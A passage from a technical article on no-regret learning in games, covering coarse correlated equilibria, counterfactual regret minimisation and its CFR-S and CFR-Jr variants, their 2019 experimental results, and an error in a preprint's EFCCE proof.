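Now group the rounds by the combination that occurred. The combination $\pi$ came up in $T\bar\mu^T(\pi)$ rounds and contributed the same difference each time. Dividing by $T$ gives

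$$\sum_{\pi}\bar\mu^T(\pi)\bigl[u_i(\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\bigr]\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is player $i$'s expected gain from declining a plan drawn from $\bar\mu^T$ and playing $\hat\pi_i$ instead. Since $i$ and $\hat\pi_i$ were arbitrary, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by declining. ∎

The argument also works in reverse, so a record is an $\varepsilon$-NFCCE only if no player's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves the equivalence for two players using a mediator who picks a past round at random and tells each player to repeat what they did in that round. A player who declines faces the opponents' moves from a random past round, so a fixed plan's expected payoff equals its average payoff against their moves over all past rounds.

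The only payoff function in player $i$'s inequality is $u_i$. To keep regret low, player $i$ needs to know what each of their own plans would have earned against the others' play. They don't need to know the others' payoffs or learning rules, and the others need not be learning at all. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) calls such a condition unilateral. The NFCCEs are the distributions that satisfy all $n$ players' conditions at once, but each learner has to meet only their own. No learner has to look at the joint record of play, although anyone who wants to use the equilibrium must compile it.

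The guarantee covers only NFCCE because external regret does not measure what a player could gain by waiting for a match and then switching to c, as in the matching game.

### Mixed strategies and sampled plans

Most learning rules produce probabilities over plans, so one can record either the probabilities or the plans the players draw from them.

Take the probabilities first. In round $t$, each player $i$ has a mixed strategy $x_i^t$ over plans, and afterwards learns what each plan would have earned on average against the others' mixed strategies. Within a round the players randomise independently, so the combination $\pi$ has probability $x^t(\pi)=\prod_j x_j^t(\pi_j)$. The record is the average of these joint distributions, $\bar x^T=\frac1T\sum_t x^t$. Celli and colleagues prove that it is an $\varepsilon$-NFCCE under the same regret bound. For a fixed alternative $\hat\pi_i$, the bound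 reads

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\sum_{\pi_{-i}}u_i(\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}x_j^t(\pi_j)\;-\;\sum_{\pi}u_i(\pi)\,x^t(\pi)\Bigr]\ \le\ \varepsilon T.$$

The two inner sums have different weights, because the first leaves out player $i$'s own probabilities. Those probabilities add up to 1, so multiplying the first sum by their total changes nothing, and both sums then have the weights $x^t(\pi)$:

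$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\pi}x^t(\pi)\bigl[u_i(\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\bigr]\ \le\ \varepsilon T.$$

Dividing by $T$ replaces $x^t$ with $\bar x^T$ and gives the $\varepsilon$-NFCCE condition. This version has no sampling error. Each $x^t$ is a product of independent strategies, but the average $\bar x^T$ usually isn't, because the players' strategies change together from round to round.

Now suppose that each player draws a plan $\pi_i^t$ from $x_i^t$ and plays it, and that the record contains the plans drawn. The theorem applies to the regret of these plans, but a learning rule typically guarantees low regret for the mixed strategies. If each learner's feedback is the value of every plan against the plans that the others actually drew, the two regrets differ by

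$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_i(x_i^t,\pi_{-i}^t)-u_i(\pi_i^t,\pi_{-i}^t)\bigr],$$

which is the player's accumulated bad luck. Each term is zero on average, given the past and the others' draws, and it lies in an interval no longer than the range of payoffs $\Delta$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent terms of this kind can stray from its mean, and Azuma's version allows the terms to depend on the past, as they do here. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the record is therefore an NFCCE up to an error of

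$$\varepsilon+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

With two players, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a probability of 99%, the extra term falls to 0.1 after 265 rounds, however many plans the game has.

The number of plans matters if the feedback is the expected value against the others' mixed strategies while the record still contains the draws. Luck then also affects what each alternative plan would have earned, and the bound has to cover all alternatives at once. The extra term becomes $\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(N/\delta)/T}$, where $N$ is the total number of plans across all players. In the game with the thirty-sided die, $N$ is about a billion, and the term falls to 0.1 after about 5,100 rounds.

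*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states the theorem with expected regret in place of $\varepsilon T$. A bound on expected regret applies to the record averaged over all possible outcomes of the draws, but the regret in a single run can exceed the bound.

### Why the product of averages fails

It would be convenient to store one average strategy per player instead of a joint record. Celli and colleagues show with a small game that this can destroy the equilibrium:

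| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the players alternate between both playing L and both playing R, each earns 1 in every round. Always playing L would also earn 1 per round, and always playing R would average only 1/2, so both players have zero external regret. After an even number of rounds, the record gives probability 1/2 to each of the two combinations, and it is an NFCCE.

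Each player's average strategy is to play L half the time and R half the time. If the players drew from these averages independently, all four cells would be equally likely and each player's expected payoff would be 3/4. A player who always played L would expect 1, so the product of the averages is only a 1/4-approximate NFCCE, and more rounds of the same play don't improve it.

With two players, replacing their joint play with the product of their average strategies doesn't change the value of declining, which depends only on the opponent's average strategy. It lowers the value of obeying, which depended on the players choosing the same letter in the same round. With three or more players, the value of declining can also change, because the product removes the correlation among the opponents.

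Celli and colleagues chose the alternating strategies by hand, but a standard learning rule can have the same problem. They ran regret matching on a variation of Shapley's game, a three-by-three game where learning rules are known to cycle. The error of the product of the players' average strategies also cycled and did not fall to zero. An algorithm for general games therefore has to keep some form of the joint distribution, which takes extra work when strategies are defined on a game tree.

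In two-player zero-sum games, the product of averages does work. Let $u$ be player 1's payoff and $-u$ player 2's, let $x^t$ and $y^t$ be their strategies in sequence form, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of these vectors. In the sum of the two regrets, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel:

$$R_1^T+R_2^T=\max_x\sum_{t}u(x,y^t)-\min_y\sum_{t}u(x^t,y)=T\Bigl[\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)\Bigr].$$

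Only those payoffs in the calculation depended on how the players' moves coincided. The bracket equals the sum of what player 1 could gain by deviating from $\bar x$ and what player 2 could gain by deviating from $\bar y$. If each average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$, so the averages form a $2\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) traces many game-solving methods to this connection, including those behind the breakthroughs in large games with hidden information.

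Hartline writes that Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide in two-player zero-sum games. This is true of the payoffs and of each player's average strategy, but not of the joint distributions. Suppose two players of ordinary rock–paper–scissors cycle through rock, paper and scissors in step, tying every round. Each earns 0 and would also have earned 0 over a full cycle with any fixed choice, so their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player chooses each move one third of the time, which matches the Nash strategy, but the two players' choices are perfectly correlated.

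### Convergence to a set

If every player's average regret tends to zero or below as $T$ grows, the distance between the record and the nearest NFCCE tends to zero. Celli and colleagues prove this for sampled plans by contradiction. Suppose that for infinitely many values of $T$, the record were at least some fixed distance from every NFCCE. Probability distributions over finitely many combinations of plans form a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of these records would converge. Its limit would satisfy every NFCCE inequality because average regret is at most zero in the limit. The limit would therefore be an NFCCE, which contradicts the assumed distance.

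The record need not converge to any particular equilibrium. In the game with L and R, suppose both players play L for one round, R for two, L for four, and so on, doubling the length of each block. Both earn 1 in every round and have no regret, and the record after every round is an NFCCE. But the share of rounds in which they played L keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

The strategies may fail to settle even when the record does. Hartline's example is a version of rock–paper–scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and a tie is worth −6 to both players. Starting from rock against scissors, the players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's last move. They cycle forever through the six combinations without a tie, so the record approaches an even mixture of the six, which is a correlated equilibrium.

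A learner can also spend long periods far from the long-run frequencies. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) simulated Hart and Mas-Colell's main rule on matching pennies, a zero-sum game where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. The frequencies over the whole history converged, but those within 200-round windows stayed away from equilibrium for long stretches. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that play can even be chaotic. In their family of games, six players, each with two strategies, follow a continuous-time learning rule from symmetric starting points. Their strategies never settle, although the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria and each player's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium.

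The theorem therefore applies to long-run averages, such as what players earn over many rounds. It doesn't predict what they will do in the next round, and the strategies they are using when learning stops may be far from an equilibrium.

### The converse

No-regret play always approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, Monnot and Piliouras (2017) prove that for any coarse correlated equilibrium of a finite game, there are no-regret learning rules, one per player, that produce a record of play converging to it. The result applies to NFCCE because a finite tree game has a finite table of plans.

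The construction requires an equilibrium whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/K$ for some whole number $K$. The players agree in advance on a schedule of $K$ combinations, in which a combination with probability $m/K$ appears $m$ times, and they repeat it as long as everyone follows it. For the even mixture in the matching game, $K$ is 2 and the schedule is A–d with A, then B–d with B. A player who sees anyone depart from the schedule switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret rule, such as regret matching.

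While everyone complies, the record converges to the chosen equilibrium. Each player's rule must also have no regret when opponents do not comply. Regret over each complete cycle is at most zero because the schedule reproduces an equilibrium. The rounds after the last complete cycle, up to and including the departure, add at most $K\Delta$. After the departure, the ordinary rule ensures that the additional regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Average regret therefore goes to zero as $T$ grows.

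If the equilibrium has irrational probabilities, a schedule of fixed length can't match it exactly but can approximate it as closely as the players like. The players must also be able to detect departures from the schedule. In a tree game they may never see one another's full plans, but with full feedback they can compare the value of each of their own plans with the value it should have had under the schedule. A departure that leaves all these values unchanged also leaves their regret unchanged, so they don't need to detect it.

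The converse rules out any sharper prediction from the no-regret property alone. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) shows that this remains true under a stricter standard. Learners must do as well as the best sequence of actions that changes a limited number of times, where the limit grows more slowly than $T$. Any closed set that the record is certain to approach must still contain every coarse correlated equilibrium.

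Coarse correlated equilibria can include moves that no player would knowingly choose, as in Moulin and Vial's game. Piliouras and colleagues construct more extreme cases in congestion games, where players choose among resources that become worse for each user as more players use them. In every round, all players use strategies that are strictly worse than some alternative whatever the others do, yet their regret vanishes.

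Such examples depend on rules built to follow a schedule, and many common learning rules behave better. Hartline describes mean-based learners, a class that includes multiplicative weights, which rarely choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best one's. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) proves that if two mean-based learners converge to a joint distribution, neither uses a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better against the moves the opponent actually makes. In the matching game, A–c weakly dominates A–d, so two such learners choosing among whole plans cannot converge to the even mixture of A–d with A and B–d with B.

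## Counterfactual regret minimisation and keeping the joint distribution

A no-regret learner that treats whole plans as actions has too many plans to update on a large game tree. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead runs a separate small learner at each information set, so a round takes one pass over the tree. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* to compute Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, and tested it on poker. CFR keeps regret low in any game with perfect recall, but it usually outputs one average strategy per player, and these strategies need not give an NFCCE when payoffs don't sum to zero.

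### One update, step by step

Take a game in which player 1 first chooses Out, which ends the game and pays player 1 2 points, or In. After In, player 2 chooses Block, Left or Right. Block ends the game and pays player 1 nothing. Otherwise player 1 picks Up or Down, without knowing whether player 2 went Left or Right, and receives:

| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 chose Left** | 8 | 0 |
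| **Player 2 chose Right** | 0 | 4 |

Player 1 has two decision points, the root and the information set $J$ that follows In if player 2 does not block. Player 1's learning does not use player 2's payoffs.

The local learner at an information set $I$ compares actions by their counterfactual values. The counterfactual value of action $a$ at $I$ in round $t$ is

$$v^t(I,a)=\sum_{z\in Z_{I,a}}p_{-i}^t(z)\;p_i^t(z\mid I,a)\;u_i(z).$$

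Here $p_{-i}^t(z)$ is the probability that chance and the other players make all their moves on the path to leaf $z$, and $p_i^t(z\mid I,a)$ is the probability that player $i$ makes their remaining moves after $a$. The formula leaves out player $i$'s probabilities up to and including the choice at $I$, so it values $a$ as if player $i$ had set out to reach $I$ and choose $a$ there. This is why the value is called "counterfactual". The value $V^t(I)$ of the player's current strategy at $I$ is the average of the action values, weighted by the current probability of each action.

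The program computes these values from the leaves upwards. Let $C(I,a)$ be the information sets where player $i$ may move next after $a$, and let $\ell^t(I,a)$ be the contribution of leaves that follow $a$ without another move by player $i$. Then

$$v^t(I,a)=\ell^t(I,a)+\sum_{I'\in C(I,a)}V^t(I').$$

Each local learner adds $v^t(I,a)-V^t(I)$ to its running regret $R_I(a)$ for every action $a$, then uses regret matching to turn these regrets into action probabilities for the next round.

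In round 1, all regrets are zero, so player 1 randomises evenly at both decision points. Suppose player 2 blocks with probability 1/2 and goes Left or Right with probability 1/4 each.

| | Out (root) | In (root) | Up ($J$) | Down ($J$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in round 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Counterfactual value | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Value of the current mixture | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
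| Regret after round 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Probability in round 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At $J$, Up yields 8 against Left, which has probability 1/4, so Up's counterfactual value is 2. Down yields 4 against Right, which also has probability 1/4, so Down's counterfactual value is 1. The even mixture of Up and Down is worth 1.5, which is also the value of In at the root because Block adds nothing. Out is worth 2, so the learner at the root now prefers Out.

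In round 2, player 1 therefore plays Out with certainty. Suppose player 2 stops blocking and goes Left or Right with probability 1/2 each. Up is then worth 4 and Down 2. Player 1 would now choose Up at $J$, so In is worth 4. The root's running regrets become 0.25 for Out and $-0.25+2=1.75$ for In, so player 1 plays In with probability 7/8 in round 3. Counterfactual values ignore the player's own earlier moves, so the learner at $J$ also receives new values in round 2, even though player 1 had no chance of reaching $J$.

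### From local regret to total regret

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's external regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets:

$$R_i^T\ \le\ \sum_{I}\Bigl[\max_{a}R_I^T(a)\Bigr]^+.$$

In the example, player 1's expected payoff was 1.75 in round 1 and 2 in round 2. Playing In–Up would have earned 2 and then 4, so player 1's external regret is $6-3.75=2.25$. The largest local regrets are 1.75 at the root and 0.5 at $J$, which also add up to 2.25. The bound was looser after round 1, when the external regret was 0.25 and the positive local regrets added up to 0.75.

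To see why the inequality holds, let $R_{\downarrow I}^T$ be the regret for not having used the best fixed continuation from $I$ onwards, measured in counterfactual values. That continuation begins with some action $a$. Part of its advantage comes from choosing $a$ and then playing on as the player actually did. The rest comes from playing better at the information sets that follow:

$$R_{\downarrow I}^T=\max_{a}\Bigl[R_I^T(a)+\sum_{I'\in C(I,a)}R_{\downarrow I'}^T\Bigr].$$

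The later terms need no extra weights, because counterfactual values are already computed as if the player moves towards $I'$. The right-hand side is at most the largest $R_I^T(a)$ plus the sum of the positive parts of $R_{\downarrow I'}^T$ over every $I'$ that can come next, whichever action leads there. Repeating this step down the tree gives the theorem. Under perfect recall, no information set follows two different actions of the same player at $I$, so the sum counts each information set only once. If the player has several first information sets, we can join them with an artificial first move, which adds no regret because it has only one action.

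Zinkevich and colleagues wrote this argument for two-player zero-sum games. It does not depend on the number of other players or their payoffs, so it also applies to general-sum games with many players.

Regret matching keeps each local regret below $\Delta\sqrt{A_iT}$, where $A_i$ is the largest number of actions at any of player $i$'s information sets. With $X_i$ information sets, the average external regret satisfies

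$$\frac{R_i^T}{T}\ \le\ \Delta X_i\sqrt{\frac{A_i}{T}}.$$

For the player who sees a thirty-sided die, $X_i=30$ and $A_i=2$. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound falls to 0.1 after 180,000 rounds, compared with about a hundred billion for regret matching over whole plans. Even 180,000 is pessimistic, because each side of the die comes up only one time in thirty, so the counterfactual values at each information set differ by at most 1/30. This makes each information set's regret bound thirty times smaller, and the thirty bounds then add up to $\sqrt{2/T}$, which reaches 0.1 after 200 rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that distinguishing more hands in poker does not raise the bound on the number of rounds, although it makes each full pass over the tree longer.

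They tested CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has just under $10^{18}$ game states. By grouping similar hands they reduced it to a game with $1.65\times10^{12}$ states, and they drew the cards at random in each round so that a round visited only 18,496 of them. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the best possible opponent in the reduced game could win only 0.0022 small bets per hand. (A small bet is the fixed bet of the first two betting rounds.)

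### What the average strategies leave out

The output of that computation was each player's average strategy. CFR does not average the move probabilities directly. It weights each round by the probability that the player's own moves reach the information set:

$$\bar x_i(a\mid I)=\frac{\sum_t q_i^t(\sigma(I))\,x_i^t(a\mid I)}{\sum_t q_i^t(\sigma(I))}.$$

In the two rounds above, player 1's strategy at $J$ chose Up with probability 1/2 and then 1. Round 2 gets no weight at $J$ because player 1 played Out in that round, so the average strategy plays Up with probability 1/2 rather than 3/4. This weighting gives the average of the player's sequence-form vectors, and storing that average takes the same amount of memory regardless of the number of rounds.

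As the game with L and R showed, the product of such averages can fail to be an NFCCE in a general-sum game. The players' regret is still low and the average of their joint strategies is an approximate NFCCE, but standard CFR does not store that average.

Celli and colleagues found that the error of CFR's average strategies also cycles in a tree version of Shapley's game. Player 1 plays a card numbered 0, 1 or 2, player 2 plays a hidden card from the same range, and player 1 then plays again. Who scores depends on the remainder when the sum of the cards is divided by 3. They knew of no earlier case of such cycling being observed in practice.

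Low regret can produce strong play even without an equilibrium guarantee. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* that regret minimisers had already reached superhuman performance in multi-player poker.

### Sampling plans: CFR-S

The first fix by Celli and colleagues is CFR with sampling (CFR-S). In each round, every player draws an action at each of their information sets from the current probabilities, and these actions together form the player's plan. The local learners then compute their values against the plans that the other players drew, using the player's own drawn actions for the rest of the game. CFR-S records the combination of plans from each round and outputs the empirical frequency of these combinations.

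Celli and colleagues show that the regret decomposition also works for sampled plans, so the record of play approaches the set of NFCCEs with probability 1. Average regret falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The players still need full feedback, because they must evaluate actions they did not take. The method needs further changes before players can learn only from the games they play.

Random draws make the record noisy. A program usually samples to avoid visiting most of the tree, but CFR-S must still update information sets that the player's own draw rules out. One conference reviewer of the paper by Celli and colleagues called CFR-S the "most unnatural CFR variant" they had read, and the summary of the reviews recommended cutting most of it. Sampling makes more sense when people are playing the game, because they have to make definite moves. It makes less sense when a program controls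 every player and knows all the probabilities.

### Rebuilding mixtures of plans: CFR-Jr

The second repair, CFR with joint distribution reconstruction (CFR-Jr), runs ordinary CFR and uses no sampling. After every round, it converts each player's move-by-move strategy into a mixture of plans, multiplies the players' mixtures together, and adds the product to a running average. By the theorem for mixed strategies in the previous section, this average is an $\varepsilon$-NFCCE if no player's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$.

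The obvious conversion multiplies the move probabilities within each plan. For the player with the thirty-sided die, that can give a positive probability to all $2^{30}$ plans. But many different mixtures lead to the same probability at every leaf, and CFR-Jr needs only one of them. It finds a small one with a greedy procedure:

1. Give each leaf $z$ a remaining weight $\omega_z$, initially the probability that the player's own moves allow $z$.
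2. For each plan, look at the smallest remaining weight among the leaves it allows, and choose the plan for which this number is largest.
3. Add that plan to the mixture with this number as its probability, and subtract the number from every leaf the plan allows.
4. Repeat until all the weights are zero.

The program works backward from the last information sets and, at each one, picks the action that leaves the larger minimum, so it does not have to list the plans in step 2.

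In the coin-flip game from the first section, player 2 sees the coin and chooses Left or Right. Suppose player 2 currently goes Left with probability 2/3 after heads and 1/2 after tails. Each plan in the table lists the move after heads, then the move after tails. The last four columns show what remains at the leaves under each move.

| Plan chosen | Probability | Heads, Left | Heads, Right | Tails, Left | Tails, Right |
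|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Left, Left | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Right, Right | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Left, Right | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first step, Left has the larger weight after heads, and the two moves tie after tails. Choosing Left in both cases gives a plan whose smallest weight is 1/2, so the plan gets probability 1/2. In the second step, Right has the larger weight in both cases, 1/3 after heads and 1/2 after tails, so the plan that always chooses Right gets the smaller of these, 1/3. The leaf after player 1's Out is compatible with every plan, so its weight falls at each step, from 1 to 1/2, then 1/6, then 0.

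The resulting mixture uses three plans, while independent draws after heads and tails would use all four. Player 2's two choices are now correlated, but the coin lands on only one side in each play of the game, so the probability of reaching each leaf doesn't change.

The procedure can always subtract another plan while some probability remains unassigned. Subtracting a multiple of a plan preserves the sequence-form constraints, so the weights are always a valid strategy multiplied by the remaining probability. Each information set that the player can still reach therefore has an action with positive weight. Every step also brings at least one leaf's weight to zero, so the procedure ends after at most $|Z|$ steps, where $|Z|$ is the number of leaves. Since each step takes time proportional to $|Z|$, Celli and colleagues conclude that the mixture contains at most $|Z|$ plans and takes $O(|Z|^2)$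 time to find. With the thirty-sided die, this limits the mixture to 121 plans, but the actual maximum is 31. Each step before the last must eliminate one of the two moves after some side of the die, and one move must remain for every side, so at most 30 steps can come before the last.

### A simpler way to keep the same distribution

The reviewers asked whether the conversion was needed. One suggested storing every player's strategy from each round, then having the mediator pick a past round at random and everyone play their strategy from that round. This gives exactly the same joint distribution over leaves as CFR-Jr. Each player can store their own strategies, so the mediator only needs to announce a round number. The announcement must come after everyone has agreed to take part, because otherwise players would learn something about the others' moves before committing.

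This takes at most about $T|Z|$ numbers per player. The reviewer estimated the worst case for CFR-Jr's record at $T|Z|^2$, because multiplying two mixtures creates an entry for every pair of plans, and more players make the product larger. CFR-Jr gives an explicit list of plan combinations and their probabilities, which is convenient for a mediator who wants to draw complete plans, but it is not guaranteed to save space.

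Celli and colleagues also tested CFR-Jr-$k$, which rebuilds the mixtures only every $k$ rounds. CFR's early strategies are close to uniform and so produce large mixtures. In two versions of three-player Kuhn poker, the most frequent rebuilding needed up to ten times as much storage as the least frequent. All versions converged well, but the theorem does not cover the result when rounds are skipped. For example, if the players of the matching game alternate between the match on A and the match on B, a record of every second round contains only one of the matches. Player 1 could then decline and earn 4 instead of 3, so the record is not an NFCCE.

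### The 2019 experiments

Celli and colleagues compared both algorithms with column generation, which they had developed for finding optimal NFCCEs. Column generation solves a linear program with only a few combinations of plans, then searches for a combination that would improve the solution, adds it and solves again. They let it stop at the first exact NFCCE it found, even if that NFCCE was not optimal. The learning algorithms had to reach an error of 5%, 0.5% or 0.05% of the payoff range $\Delta$. All methods ran for at most 24 hours on a 32-core machine.

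The test games came from four families:

- In three-player Kuhn poker, each player receives one card and there is one round of betting.
- Three-player Leduc poker adds a shared card and a second betting round.
- In Goofspiel, players bid cards from their hands for prize cards of different values. The experiments used two or three players, four cards per hand and four rules for ties.
- The random games had three players and trees 12 or 15 moves deep, with 20 games of each depth.

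A selection of the running times follows. CFR-S times are averages over 50 runs.

| Game | Information sets | CFR-S: 5% / 0.5% / 0.05% | CFR-Jr: 5% / 0.5% / 0.05% | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 6 ranks | 72 | 1.4 s / 9 h 15 min / >24 h | 1.0 s / 13 s / 11 min | 3 h 47 min |
| Kuhn, 10 ranks | 120 | 23 s / >24 h / >24 h | 7 s / 73 s / 4 h 11 min | >24 h |
| Leduc, 8 ranks | 4,704 | 13 h 55 min / >24 h / >24 h | 20 min / >24 h / >24 h | >24 h |
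| Goofspiel, 3 players, prize discarded if all tie | 98,508 | 1 h 13 min / >24 h / >24 h | 12 min / 1 h 50 min / >24 h | >24 h |
| Goofspiel, 3 players, prize discarded on any tie | 98,508 | 33 min / 15 h 32 min / 17 h 30 min | 1 h 21 min / 5 h / >24 h | >24 h |
| Random, depth 15 | 24,542 | 22 min / 4 h 28 min / 7 h 50 min | 4 min / 15 min / 3 h 3 min | >24 h |

Column generation finished only on the two smallest Kuhn games, so learning considerably extended the range of solvable games. However, only column generation was meant to find an exact equilibrium. One reviewer found the result unsurprising because the comparison was between a polynomial algorithm and an exponential one.

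CFR-Jr was usually much faster than CFR-S, but less consistently than Celli and colleagues write. On Goofspiel with prizes discarded on any tie, CFR-S was faster at the loosest accuracy and was the only one to reach the strictest. It also reached 0.05% on three of the four two-player Goofspiel games in about four hours, while CFR-Jr ran out of time. Those three games count as one result because they differ only in which ties discard the prize, and those rules are equivalent with two players.

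The average times for CFR-S at strict accuracies are hard to interpret. For random games of depth 12, the longer results give an average of 10 hours to reach 0.1% but 3 hours to reach 0.05%. A run can't reach the stricter target before the looser one, so unless there is a misprint, the two averages must cover different sets of runs.

The reviewers also objected that the paper has no theorem bounding CFR-Jr's error after $T$ rounds. CFR's own bound provides one, since it limits the error to the largest value of $\Delta X_i\sqrt{A_i/T}$ among the players. But the bound is a poor guide to the observed speed. In the six-rank Kuhn game, each player has 24 information sets with two actions, so the bound guarantees an error of 0.5% only after about 46 million rounds. CFR-Jr, written in Python, reached that error in 13 seconds, which is far too short for that many passes over the tree.

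### How good the equilibria were

Celli and colleagues also compared the players' total payoff with the highest total that any NFCCE allows. The ratio has no meaning in the poker games, where the total is always zero. These are the results for Goofspiel:

| Rule for ties | 2 players: CFR-S | 2 players: CFR-Jr | 3 players: CFR-S | 3 players: CFR-Jr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize carried over if all tie | 0.979 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
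| Prize discarded if all tie | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Prize discarded if the highest card is tied | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Prize discarded on any tie | 0.919 | 0.976 | 0.692 | 0.730 |

In the random games, CFR-Jr reached a ratio of 0.897 at depth 12 and 0.931 at depth 15, and CFR-S reached 0.907 and 0.924. Celli and colleagues describe CFR-Jr's welfare as always nearly optimal, but a ratio of 0.730 does not fit that description, because it means the players in that game together won 27% less prize value than the best NFCCE would have given them.

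High ratios are also weak evidence of good play when a prize carries over after a tie, because nearly all outcomes then have the same total and almost any play scores close to 1. Discarding prizes on any tie makes the total depend much more on how well the players coordinate, and the three-player game with this rule produced the worst result.

Two reviewers asked how the authors knew the optimal total when column generation had not finished on any of these games within 24 hours. Low regret leads to an NFCCE, but the theory doesn't guarantee that its welfare is good. Celli and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a polynomial fraction of the optimal total in games with three or more players, counting chance as a player.

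### Methods since 2019

Faster methods have replaced the column generation used in 2019 to compute optimal equilibria. Zhang and colleagues represent the possible correlated strategies as a directed graph and solve a linear program on it. The graph's size depends on how much private information the players can have at any publicly known stage of the game. For NFCCE, it grows roughly as $(b+1)^k$, where $k$ is the largest total number of private states across the players at one such stage and $b$ is the largest number of actions at a node.

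This is very fast when $k$ is small. On a two-player battleship game with 191,916 leaves and $k=12$, the linear program found an optimal NFCCE in under three seconds, while column generation methods had not finished after six hours. On a ride-sharing game with only 4,096 leaves but $k=44$, the graph did not fit in 64 GB of memory. An improved column generation method found an optimal NFCCE on the same game in about three seconds. Its predecessor took roughly as long, and the improvement helped mainly with the harder extensive-form notions.

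Zhang and colleagues also computed optimal NFCCEs for large three-player games, which they say no one had done before. The players' payoffs had a constant total in all those games, so the experiments do not include the three-player Goofspiel games on which CFR-Jr's welfare varied most. CFR still has the advantage of never having to build a description of all correlated strategies. The memory it needs for regrets grows only with the number of information sets and actions, and the joint distribution can be stored as a file of past strategies.

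## Whether ordinary CFR reaches the extensive-form notion

CFR keeps external regret low, so its record of play approaches the set of NFCCEs. *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, an April 2020 preprint by Celli, Marchesi and colleagues, states that the record of unmodified CFR also approaches the set of EFCCEs. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which it does not. The evidence favours Morrill and colleagues, because the preprint's proof contains an error and a two-player example refutes the theorem that the proof relies on.

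### The claim and its proof

The preprint analyses CFR-S, the variant with sampled plans. After round $t$, the learner at each information set $I$ updates the running regret of each action $a$:

$$R_I(a)\ \leftarrow\ R_I(a)+v^t(I,a)-v^t(I,a_I^t),$$

where $a_I^t$ is the action that the player drew at $I$. A round in which the player's own earlier draws rule $I$ out counts as much as one in which they lead there.

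EFCCE uses a different weighting. A trigger agent for $I$ gains nothing in rounds when the player's own moves avoid $I$. Let $V^t(I,\hat\pi)$ be the counterfactual value of the agent's continuation $\hat\pi$, $V^t(I)$ that of the player's current strategy, and $q_i^t(\sigma(I))$ the probability that the player's own moves lead to $I$. The two regrets are

$$\underbrace{\max_{\hat\pi}\sum_{t}\bigl[V^t(I,\hat\pi)-V^t(I)\bigr]}_{\text{counterfactual regret from } I \text{ onwards}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\max_{\hat\pi}\sum_{t}q_i^t(\sigma(I))\bigl[V^t(I,\hat\pi)-V^t(I)\bigr]}_{\text{coarse trigger regret at } I}.$$

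The two regrets are equal at a player's first information sets, where $q_i^t$ is 1. They also agree up to a constant factor wherever $q_i^t$ is the same in every round. But if a player tends to visit $I$ in the rounds when some continuation would have done well, the second regret can be large while the first is zero.

The preprint's theorem states that low counterfactual regret at every information set is enough for EFCCE. Its proof rewrites $V^t(I,\hat\pi)-V^t(I)$ as the difference between the payoffs of two complete plans at the leaves below $I$. This is correct when the player's drawn plan leads to $I$. When the plan avoids $I$, its payoff at those leaves is zero, but $V^t(I)$ still measures what the drawn actions would have earned if the player had reached $I$. A later step explicitly assumes that the plan leads to $I$, but the proof then sums over all rounds, including any in which the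 plan avoids $I$.

*No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Celli, Marchesi and colleagues), the version published at NeurIPS later that year, has a narrower title, and its abstract and list of contributions no longer mention EFCCE. It keeps the preprint's other main result, a modified form of CFR that reaches EFCE. The error does not affect that result, because the regret used there counts only rounds in which the player's plan reaches the trigger. In 2021, when Farina and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the preprint, presented a separate algorithm for EFCCE, they credited the 2019 variants of CFR only with reaching NFCCE.

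### Zero local regret without an EFCCE

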